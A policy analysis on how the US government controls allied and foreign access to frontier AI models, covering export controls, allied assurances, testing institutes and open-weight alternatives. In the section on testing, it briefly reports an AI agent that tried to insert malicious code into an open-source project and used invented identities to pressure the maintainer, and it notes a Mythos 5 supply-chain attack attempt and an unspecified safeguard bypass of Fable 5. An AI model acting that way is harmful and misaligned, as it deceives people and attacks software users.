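The executive order sets up a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and the NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. If the model is covered, the developer can offer the government a preview of up to 30 days and work with it to choose the other trusted partners who get early access.

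That last step matters most to foreigners because, although the order does not require trusted partners to be American, it gives American officials a say in who they are. By July, officials could apparently veto partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their partner lists, although the White House called participation voluntary. The review process that officials settled in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so it does not cover the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell in October whether the unpublished framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

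Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly meant to get the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments with security duties using the best commercial models quickly. It also tells agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage practice attacks and strengthen data centre security.

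The memorandum's public text sets no limit on foreign access and contains few commitments to allies. The director of national intelligence must study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department must plan how to share the results with allies "as appropriate". An ally might therefore receive an American assessment of a Chinese model, but this sharing requirement does not cover findings about American models. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain further provisions.

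The memorandum also shows that early access has uses besides testing. It calls for closing the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency that relies on a flaw to break into an adversary's network has a reason to keep that flaw secret, even from allies. This is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive argument for letting the United States test models first.

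Export controls are the compulsory instrument. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. His second letter listed the exempted organisations in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department can therefore cut off access worldwide and then restore it one user at a time.

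The legal basis for this control is uncertain because remote use of a model may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might argue that access amounts to a release of the technology if a user can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, a process called distillation. But under the department's own guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a different theory, that the model's answers are the controlled technology when they contain what someone needs to build something like a cyberattack tool. That theory is more plausible for a hacking model than for most software, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers, whereas the June letter restricted the models themselves.

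### Supporters, and a head start of weeks

The policy's main supporter outside government is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. Its paper *Under the Radar* (2026) praises both the executive order and the export controls and argues that the government has "a sacred responsibility to put the security of the American people first". It also proposes that companies give agencies access to their newest models, which they use internally before anyone outside knows they exist, or at least report on them regularly. The institute estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The June order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign employees could have kept using a more capable successor.

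Its case for tighter control rests partly on a fear of spies inside the companies. It puts foreign nationals at over half of the researchers at top AI companies, and unvetted Chinese nationals at "perhaps as much as 50%" of all researchers. For the share to reach 50%, most of the foreign researchers would have to be Chinese, and none of the Chinese researchers could have been vetted, so the figure is better read as a worst case than as an estimate.

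Other support is more conditional. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defended the order against Anthropic the day after it came out. Two weeks later, after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a model, he warned against restricting access and recalled Trump's earlier strategy of winning the AI race through innovation: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes this as a split among people who all want America to stay ahead of China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. But he wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and his proposal dealt with dangerous models, not foreign users.

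Many of the people a head start is meant to help opposed the June order. Reuters reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift it.

A narrower policy would keep the American preview but limit it to weeks, as the executive order already does. The order allows 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbyists objected, according to Chatham House. The preview can start up to 30 days before a model is released to other trusted partners, which can happen well before public sale. AISI could therefore be one of those partners and still test the model before launch. The preview also need not delay the developer much. The America First Policy Institute notes that companies spend weeks preparing a finished model for the public, and agencies could test it during that time.

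This version keeps most of the defensive benefit, provided that a month is long enough to find the worst flaws and patch them. It loses most of the bargaining value, since allies have little reason to offer anything in return for access they will get in a few weeks anyway. It also does less to prevent leaks, because just as many parties eventually get access, only later.

### Policy by letter and phone call

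People who accept all four arguments can still object to how the administration has acted on them. In May 2025 it announced that it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of model weights, saying the rule stifled innovation. Thirteen months later it imposed a broader control by private letter, then withdrew it within three weeks. The September request to keep models from AISI lasted about three weeks once it was public. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the June order also conflicted with Trump's own programme, created in July 2025, to sell allies packages of American chips, software and models.

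Unpredictability undermines the policy's own aims. Companies cannot prepare for a test without knowing the standard for passing, and allies who might suddenly lose access to a model have a reason to build on Chinese open-weight models instead. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". By September even American companies were unsure how the trusted-partner programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

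Defenders reply that the government had to improvise because the risk was new and urgent. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Rozenshtein summarises Sacks's account, in which officials had seen a working method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce used the tools it had and could still replace them with something more precise, for example by publishing the technical features that make a model subject to control.

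The reply is reasonable for the weekend of 12 June if Sacks's account is right. Anthropic disputes that account, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. If that person is right, the United States did test the model first and still missed the problem.

Urgency does not explain the unpublished request that officials made in September, because they had already finished their framework by then. They dropped the request within weeks. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a general Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. So the administration can write public rules for remote access when it chooses to, though this one does not cover models. It has also begun to set firmer terms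 for developers. In October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Secrecy about the test itself is easier to defend. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in Axios that companies could game the benchmarks that regulators use, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. This justifies hiding the questions and the pass mark, but not the whole procedure. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand information or evaluate a model. The US could keep its test secret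 and still publish how long a review may take, who can appeal and when allies may see the model.

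## The case for guaranteed access and shared findings among close allies

Several researchers and former officials want the United States to turn its allies' access to models and findings into a standing commitment. They argue that allies share networks, suppliers and enemies, so one ally's ignorance endangers the rest. For example, a new model might be able to break into the software that a British engineering firm uses to exchange designs with an American shipyard. If only American agencies know this, they can warn the shipyard, but the firm may hear nothing. An attacker could break into the firm and use its connection to reach the shipyard.

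In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to the whole AI industry. They want allies to assess threats and build defences together because the industry's researchers, chips, cloud services and finance come from many countries. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point to a dilemma for the US government, since allied defenders need the same abilities that make a model worth restricting, such as finding unknown software flaws.

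The argument is strongest for systems that allies share, because a flaw in software that only the German tax office uses mainly endangers Germany. Telling an ally about a flaw also does little good if nobody there can fix it.

Britain already had a promise of access to models from 2024, when AISI announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test them jointly, exchange staff and share research. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described two institutes that would "work seamlessly with each other". Military cooperation has continued since then. On 23 September 2026 Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* reported that the two defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The next day, news broke that the White House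 had asked companies to keep new models from AISI.

### Testing together or building together

Zelikow and colleagues, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted to expand the cooperation between the two institutes, which by December 2024 had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. They proposed a defensive coalition whose members would also investigate what an enemy could make the most advanced models do, including by training them on military or intelligence data that no company has. Members might build models designed to cause harm, both to develop countermeasures and to learn to recognize the signs that a hostile state was doing the same.

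Britain and the United States would form the core and consider other allies case by case. Membership of the Five Eyes would not be enough, because that alliance grew out of cooperation on signals intelligence, though it does have experience in building trust across borders and catching spies. Under the paper's criterion, partners would need to be "ready, willing, and able", which would exclude a friendly government with no testers.

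Governments would regulate the security of this work as strictly as they regulate research on the most dangerous germs. The paper says the work will probably need Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, devised for protecting model weights. The paper does not specify what members must contribute to join, but they would be expected to pool expertise, research results, energy and capital.

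The arrangement would protect the companies' trade secrets and keep the coalition's testers separate from regulators. That separation would make it hard to include the European Commission's AI Office, which can fine developers, so ENISA would be a more natural partner.

The paper also warned that national security habits and laws, such as American arms export rules, would obstruct work between countries. It therefore accepted the choice to let civilian institutes lead. But the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so a British tester who wants the results now needs an intelligence agency's consent, which an agreement with CAISI alone would not provide.

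*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes involving allies earlier, while a model is still in training. Under American leadership, governments and companies would jointly pay for large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield wrote the plan in 2024 and modelled it on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft. Allies in that programme share the costs and are grouped into three tiers, which differ in how much members pay, how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft.

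The members would be the United States and democratic allies such as the UK, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity. In return they could use the finished model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country might hold copies of the weights. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield notes that many secure government sites admit only citizens, which could keep out allied researchers the project needs.

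Partners would learn far more from this than from a test shortly before release. They would know when a training run was due to start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. They would also see risk assessments before the run and test results during it. But the US government would probably make the final decisions, and the partners could only object or leave. The British government might therefore learn of a danger months earlier than it does now and still be unable to delay the model.

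Belfield compares the allied project with a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. It looks even less feasible now. Belfield expected training to become too expensive for almost any company, which would give developers a reason to accept government money and its conditions. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. Companies that can raise this much have little reason to share control with a dozen governments. That could change if investors lost confidence, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider the developers financially fragile.

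### What allies can offer in return

In *Cut Off*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, Leicht proposes that allies trade electricity and data centres for access to frontier models. A software company wants customers everywhere because selling one more licence costs it almost nothing. A frontier model uses scarce chips for every answer, so an extra country is worth less to an AI developer than to a software company, and an ally cannot rely on its importance as a customer to secure access.

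Under the proposal, an ally would offer American companies good terms for building data centres, including cheap or guaranteed power. In return, the companies would sign contracts promising always to provide frontier capabilities there. If they broke the promise, the ally could cut off the power and leave them with an expensive building they couldn't use. If the US government ordered them to break the promise, the government would face angry lobbying from the American technology industry. The ally would also have to secure the data centres well enough for American companies to risk running their best models there, and Leicht notes that many countries have not even started on this.

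Carrying out the threat to cut off the power would hurt the ally too, because its own businesses and hospitals may use the same data centre. It might also punish the wrong company. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that in June, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the platforms. A cloud company that owned a data centre in Britain could lose its power supply because of an order addressed to another company. Leicht would presumably welcome this, since it would give the cloud company a reason to lobby. But the June order lasted 18 days even though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts lobbied against it.

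Hosting data centres does not in itself give a country access to restricted models. The United Arab Emirates agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Customers there still could not buy Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. An ally that followed Leicht's advice would need a written guarantee of access before it connected data centres to its power supply.

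Britain may have more bargaining power than it seems. According to the University of Oxford, researchers found that the country hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The researchers treat this as a weakness, but by Leicht's reasoning, foreign ownership also gives Britain some leverage, because the owners have money at stake there.

Allies could also use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Belfield suggests that allies could withhold such resources from a purely American project and use them for one of their own. But the threat is weak, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

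*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report (Giambertoni, 2026), calls European doubts about dependence on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile". It also finds that the value of Europe's AI assets depends partly on whether general-purpose or specialised models prove more valuable. If most of the value lies in general-purpose models, which mainly American and Chinese companies build, Europe will presumably have less to offer.

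A contract would mainly secure a product for paying customers, even if the company honoured it. To learn about a model's dangers before release, the ally would also need the contract to name a testing body, such as AISI, and set a testing period.

### Standing assurances, applied to 12 June

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies and other dependent states to negotiate four assurances, like those governments use to secure supplies of energy and weapons. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before it acted, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if they lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and the teams that respond to cyber incidents when other customers lose access to a model. Secure channels would let governments share what they learn about attackers' methods.

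In return, allies could offer whatever else the United States wants. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest including the guarantees in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the United States already sells abroad. They say less about how an exempt agency should protect its access. Their plan would still be the easiest to start, because it needs no new laboratory or data centre.

The events of June 2026 show what the assurances might achieve. The table shows what each side should have learned if the assurances had covered Britain and the EU, and if AISI and ENISA had been on a list of exempt bodies.

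| Time | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June, when Anthropic released the models | The published grounds for restricting a model | The same |
| Between the report of the fault and the order | Which models the order would cover, what the fault was and what Commerce planned to do | The same, through the European Commission |
| 12 June, the day of the order | That AISI could go on using the models it had | That ENISA could go on using Fable 5; it did not yet have Mythos |
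| The following days | The reasons for the order and how to contest it | The same |

The second row matters most, but the consultation would have been short. If officials learned of the fault only after the models came out, they had at most three days. By the administration's account, they spent hours pleading with Anthropic before they turned to export controls, so allies might not have heard until Friday. Any realistic agreement would also let Washington skip consultation in an emergency, and officials would surely have called this an emergency, so London and Brussels might have received the notice and the order at the same time.

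The exemption would have helped even without any warning. With Fable 5 still running and a description of the technique, AISI could have tried the technique and judged for itself how serious the fault was. ENISA could have tried it too if it had the staff.

The exemption would have had to name organisations, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so could not have exempted all British citizens. It could, however, have kept a few known government accounts open. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options between those extremes, and a list of exempt organisations is one. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used such a list two weeks later, but the organisations that regained access were American. Even if a list had exempted some British organisations, British hospitals and companies not named on it would still have lost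 Fable 5.

The assurances would not have given Britain or the European Commission all the evidence. Consulting an ally does not oblige the United States to share intelligence, for example about the China-linked group it reportedly suspected of using Mythos. Britain might have received some through the NSA's links with the NCSC, but the Commission has no comparable relationship. Both could have learned about the fault in the model, but only Britain had much chance of learning who might be exploiting it.

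### Whether the promises would hold

An American president can drop a predecessor's promise, even one in a published rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. Eighteen close allies received preferential treatment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May, about four months after it was issued and before its main obligations took effect, and put nothing in its place.

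The agreement between the British and American institutes promised shared access to models, but it did not stop the June order from covering Britain's AISI or the White House from asking companies in September to make AISI wait. The administration made and reversed both decisions within months, so allies have to worry about losing access between elections as well as after them.

Zelikow and colleagues and Belfield both draw on the history of nuclear weapons, which gives allies little reassurance. The Eisenhower administration moved towards sharing more nuclear knowledge with allies, but the Kennedy administration retreated from this. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War but had no part in its decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards. An ally that contributes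 to a joint AI project could likewise be denied access to the model once it works.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that assurances "are never fully credible" and cite Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system despite its alliance with the United States. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models. A promise from Washington would not have obliged Anthropic to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's whole way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, was "under threat". A British parliamentary committee has warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology.

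These failures show that a promise alone is weak, but some promises are harder to break than others. Leicht's contract puts a company's investment at risk. In Belfield's partnership, the United States would lose money and supplies if its partners left. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo than a department's rule, and far harder than an understanding between officials. An ally could combine such commitments by asking the US government not to block its access and the developer to provide it, since with only one of these commitments the other party could still refuse.

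Even a weak promise would make a refusal easier to challenge. With a published rule, British officials could have asked in September which ground for restriction applied and when the restriction would end. That might have shortened the delay, though it would not have guaranteed them access to the model.

### Who counts as a close ally

The proposals disagree about whom to trust. Belfield looks mainly for democracies that can contribute, such as Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips. Zelikow and colleagues start with two countries that have working institutes and habitually share secrets. Belfield's list includes Japan, which is outside the Five Eyes, and omits New Zealand, which is a member. The 2025 framework chose eighteen countries, and allies in the tier below complained.

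No single list of allies suits every purpose. A water company needs to know which software to fix, and telling it carries little risk once a patch exists. Very few people need to know how a model helped with a nerve agent. The United States could give many allies early warnings and fixes, let fewer test the models, and share the most dangerous findings with only one or two. This would be harder to administer than one list, but it would let Germany learn about a flaw in its hospitals' software without first qualifying for weapons secrets.

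An arrangement limited to the United States and Britain could leave other countries worse informed than they are now. AISI can currently share findings from its own tests, within the limits that companies set. If it tested models jointly with the NSA, many results would become American secrets, and it would need permission to pass them on. Canada and Germany might then receive less information from Britain, even though Britain would know more. Zelikow and colleagues accept that their core group "would not be broadly inclusive". They propose wider groups around it that would discuss safety and receive guidance, testing procedures and eventually standards. These groups might teach Kenya how to test a model, but would not give it Britain's findings about a particular one.

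Britain seems willing to pass knowledge on. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to share information about the risks and capabilities of frontier models. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. They announced the partnership on 13 October, two days after the first report that Washington had dropped its objection to AISI's early access. It is too soon to tell how much Canada will receive, and Britain can share only the findings it controls.

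An agreement between Washington and London could reverse the default under originator control from the start, so that the originator's silence would count as consent to sharing. Each joint finding would come with a version that leaves out the dangerous details, which Britain could send to named allies after a fixed period unless the NSA objected in writing. Canada and Germany would then get most warnings late but without having to ask. States outside the alliances would gain only from what the two governments published, such as the criteria for restricting a model.

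## The case for other states building their own means of testing

Even with a well-drafted agreement with the United States, an ally still depends on American permission, and states outside the alliances have no such agreement. Some researchers therefore want other governments to be able to find out for themselves what AI models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, after the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. They conclude that most states need to be able to evaluate, contain and run whatever models they can get, but do not need to train frontier models.

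### Running models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy has several layers, so that a state that loses one source of AI can fall back on another. The layers are standing assurances from the United States, domestic computing centres that can run models, stored copies of open-weight models, facilities shared with other states, trained staff, and ordinary cyber security such as patching software promptly. If the US government cut off a model, as it did in June, a ministry with these layers in place would switch to a weaker model on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to practise the switch regularly for their most sensitive work.

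The strategy depends on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running to printing copies. The developer pays for training once, while the cost of running the model grows with use. A state that obtains a finished model can avoid the cost of training and pay only for its own use.

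Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the faster rate, a state that could just afford a competitive run today would need about twelve times as much money in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the run is only part of the total cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, typical of frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity.

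The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and they produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. Other countries can still build good models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

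Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's. But a state that wants such a model only for testing has little reason to build it, since it can download one.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computing centres for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent testing and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions a year, which is consistent with AISI's £66 million budget. These are still large sums for a small or poor state, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such states share facilities.

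Chips that a government has bought and installed are harder to take away than an account with Anthropic, though a state with its own computing centre may still depend on foreigners. About 70% of national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, and Kenya's planned geothermal-powered data centres rely on foreign platforms and hardware.

### What a national institute adds

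On 8 June 2026, four days before the American order, Germany decided to found its own testing institute. The idea had gained attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system, as Wählisch noted in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

The German institute began without a building or a permanent legal form. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe a "nucleus" that draws on the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. By early August it was working and in contact with its French and British counterparts. The government had not settled the institute's exact scope or financial freedom, and four cities were competing to host it. Under some proposals, it would study chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well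 as hacking.

The German institute will have no regulatory powers. Its supporters hope this will lead developers to trust it, but it also leaves Germany, like Britain, having to ask developers for access to closed models. Wählisch points out that this dependence can compromise an institute's judgement, because a company that dislikes its criticism may stop cooperating. Companies can also mention in their own reports that a government tested a model without revealing what the testers found. A national institute can therefore remedy a shortage of skilled staff, but it cannot secure access on its own.

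Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, during AISI's tests, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. AISI is one of the most experienced testing bodies, and a new one could easily make the same mistake. Wählisch wants the German institute to have strict limits on outside connections, continuous monitoring and independent reviews of serious incidents. A new institute could practise these precautions on an open-weight model, without needing a frontier one.

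AISI's trouble with access in September has led some people to ask what it should do if it cannot count on early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to put more effort into work that doesn't require such access. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool for companies and public bodies. AISI could also help set the competence standards British firms must meet before evaluating AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. They also suggest that AISI research verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think other countries would trust AISI as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

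A hospital that wants to install an AI system would benefit from certified testers, who could examine the system in the setting where the hospital will use it. A ministry preparing for attacks that use an unreleased model would benefit much less. AISI's skills could also fade, because testers who rarely see the newest models may not know which tests have become too easy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly, and note that work with the testing industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

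### What open-weight models can teach

A testing team that holds a model's weights can train the model further on examples of attacks, which a developer might refuse to allow. It can also repeat a test hundreds of times, and it doesn't have to share the results with anyone abroad.

The hardware is expensive but not prohibitive. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, the model it released in July. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Webster (2026) likewise writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A government could rent the chips for less, but a foreign cloud company could then cut off its access.

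Test results from open-weight models are most useful as a minimum estimate of the threat. If an open-weight model can break into a network, so can a criminal group with the skill and hardware to run it, and no foreign government can prevent that by restricting access. If the model fails, the testers learn very little about closed models, which were four to seven months ahead on cyber tasks when the AI Security Institute compared them.

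The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how misleading one model's failure could be. The assessment tested the model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is making the target run code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on about 20 of the 41. A government that had tested only Kimi K3 might have told its hospitals that AI could not yet do this.

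Tests on open-weight models also cannot reveal faults found only in one closed model. AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, but nobody could have learned the reason by studying Kimi K3.

### A supply that China can stop

The leading open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies. According to Just Security, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a larger share than American models had. A government that relies on Chinese models to escape American control therefore depends on decisions in Beijing.

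China has good reasons to keep publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China has much less computing power than the United States, so it benefits when developers elsewhere improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights are public, and Chinese officials and soldiers can run it offline on secret data.

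But the companies do not publish all their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back at least one Qwen model so that it can sell access to it. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop the releases, and thinks it has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, about limiting overseas access to the best models.

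On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The details come from an account linked to the state broadcaster, as reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). A large model would be covered if it had more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), took more than 10^26 calculations to train, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish and license models abroad. So the releases may well continue, but with the government's consent.

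Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the draft would cover a successor of the same size. The draft leaves out models that foreigners use through a developer's own service. If China restricted a model this way, foreign customers could still send it questions, but testers could no longer get the weights.

Before the October proposal, the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) predicted that graduated restrictions would begin around late 2028. The proposal suggests that they may begin sooner. The Indian think tank also advised India not to tie itself to either American or Chinese AI.

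Woodward and Rogoyski write that Washington was reported in July to be considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and that American technology companies protested. If the United States also controlled which foreign models its allies could use, both of an ally's options would depend on American permission. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and enough computing power to run them.

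A stored copy becomes a poorer guide to the newest models over time, though. If developers stopped publishing open-weight models when these were four to seven months behind the newest models, a government testing its last download a year later would be studying capabilities 16 to 19 months old.

### Sharing the work

Smaller states could share resources that none of them can afford alone. Under a Brookings proposal called "modular sovereignty", countries such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU would pool testing, computing power, datasets and some training, while each decided how to use the results. They would hold open-weight models in reserve and might stockpile advanced chips together. Most of the plan concerns industrial AI, where these countries have strong manufacturers, so only part of it would improve their knowledge of security risks.

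Testing looks like the easiest part to begin. Institutes could divide the work and then check each other's results. One could build a simulated hospital network, for example, while another assembled experts on toxins. Britain and Canada have made a modest start with their October agreement. The Cabinet Office says sensitive reports will pass through Five Eyes channels under the agreement, but the two countries have so far promised only to explore joint tests.

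Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) contrasts this sort of coordination with alignment, in which a country offers the United States or China data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced AI. It concedes that alignment has benefits, since the next leap in hacking ability will probably come from one of those two countries, but warns that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days after the paper appeared, the June order cut off America's allies along with everyone else. Chatham House would prefer the existing network of institutes to prepare to share warnings and support cross-border response teams. It also suggests that countries negotiate with AI companies as a bloc.

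Institutes that pool their efforts would still need access to closed models, because ten institutes without a model know no more about it than one. Pooling might help them get access, since a company would find it harder to ignore a bloc than a single small country. The EU's experience is somewhat encouraging, although ENISA still had to wait months for Mythos.

Washington might also object. Brookings lists possible responses to a larger programme, including licence conditions on chips and pressure through security relationships. It cites a draft letter in which the State Department tells countries in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The letter was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. A testing partnership is less likely than a rival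 model to provoke such a response, because it needs fewer chips and takes no customers from American companies.

### A frontier model of one's own

Some people want other states to train frontier models despite the cost. The OECD-hosted essay argues that mid-sized economies could share the expense of training and then run the finished model separately, and it cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes foreigners who now work in the United States, so it is a better measure of whom the project might attract than of whom it already has.

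In a podcast interview with Tom Reed, recorded a week after the June order, Anton Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million advanced chips for such a project. He estimated that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion. The total is far more than the cost of a single training run because the group would also have to build almost everything else a frontier company has, and then keep up with those companies.

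Getting American technology may be harder than finding the money. The group would need American chips, and Leicht thinks it would also need American coding agents, at least at the start, because the best engineers now rely on them. He doubts that an American government alarmed by Fable 5 would help Europe build an equivalent outside American control. He calls a frontier model of their own the only sure protection for these countries, but thinks they probably won't build one.

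Four months earlier, Leicht and Ball (2026) had argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies instead of racing to build it. In their summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Ball, a former White House adviser, now works at OpenAI, according to Cheung and Wang, so his employer would profit if countries took this advice. A government that uses frontier models every day would learn much about their ordinary failures, but less about their most dangerous abilities, because it would have the public versions. It could also still lose access to the models overnight.

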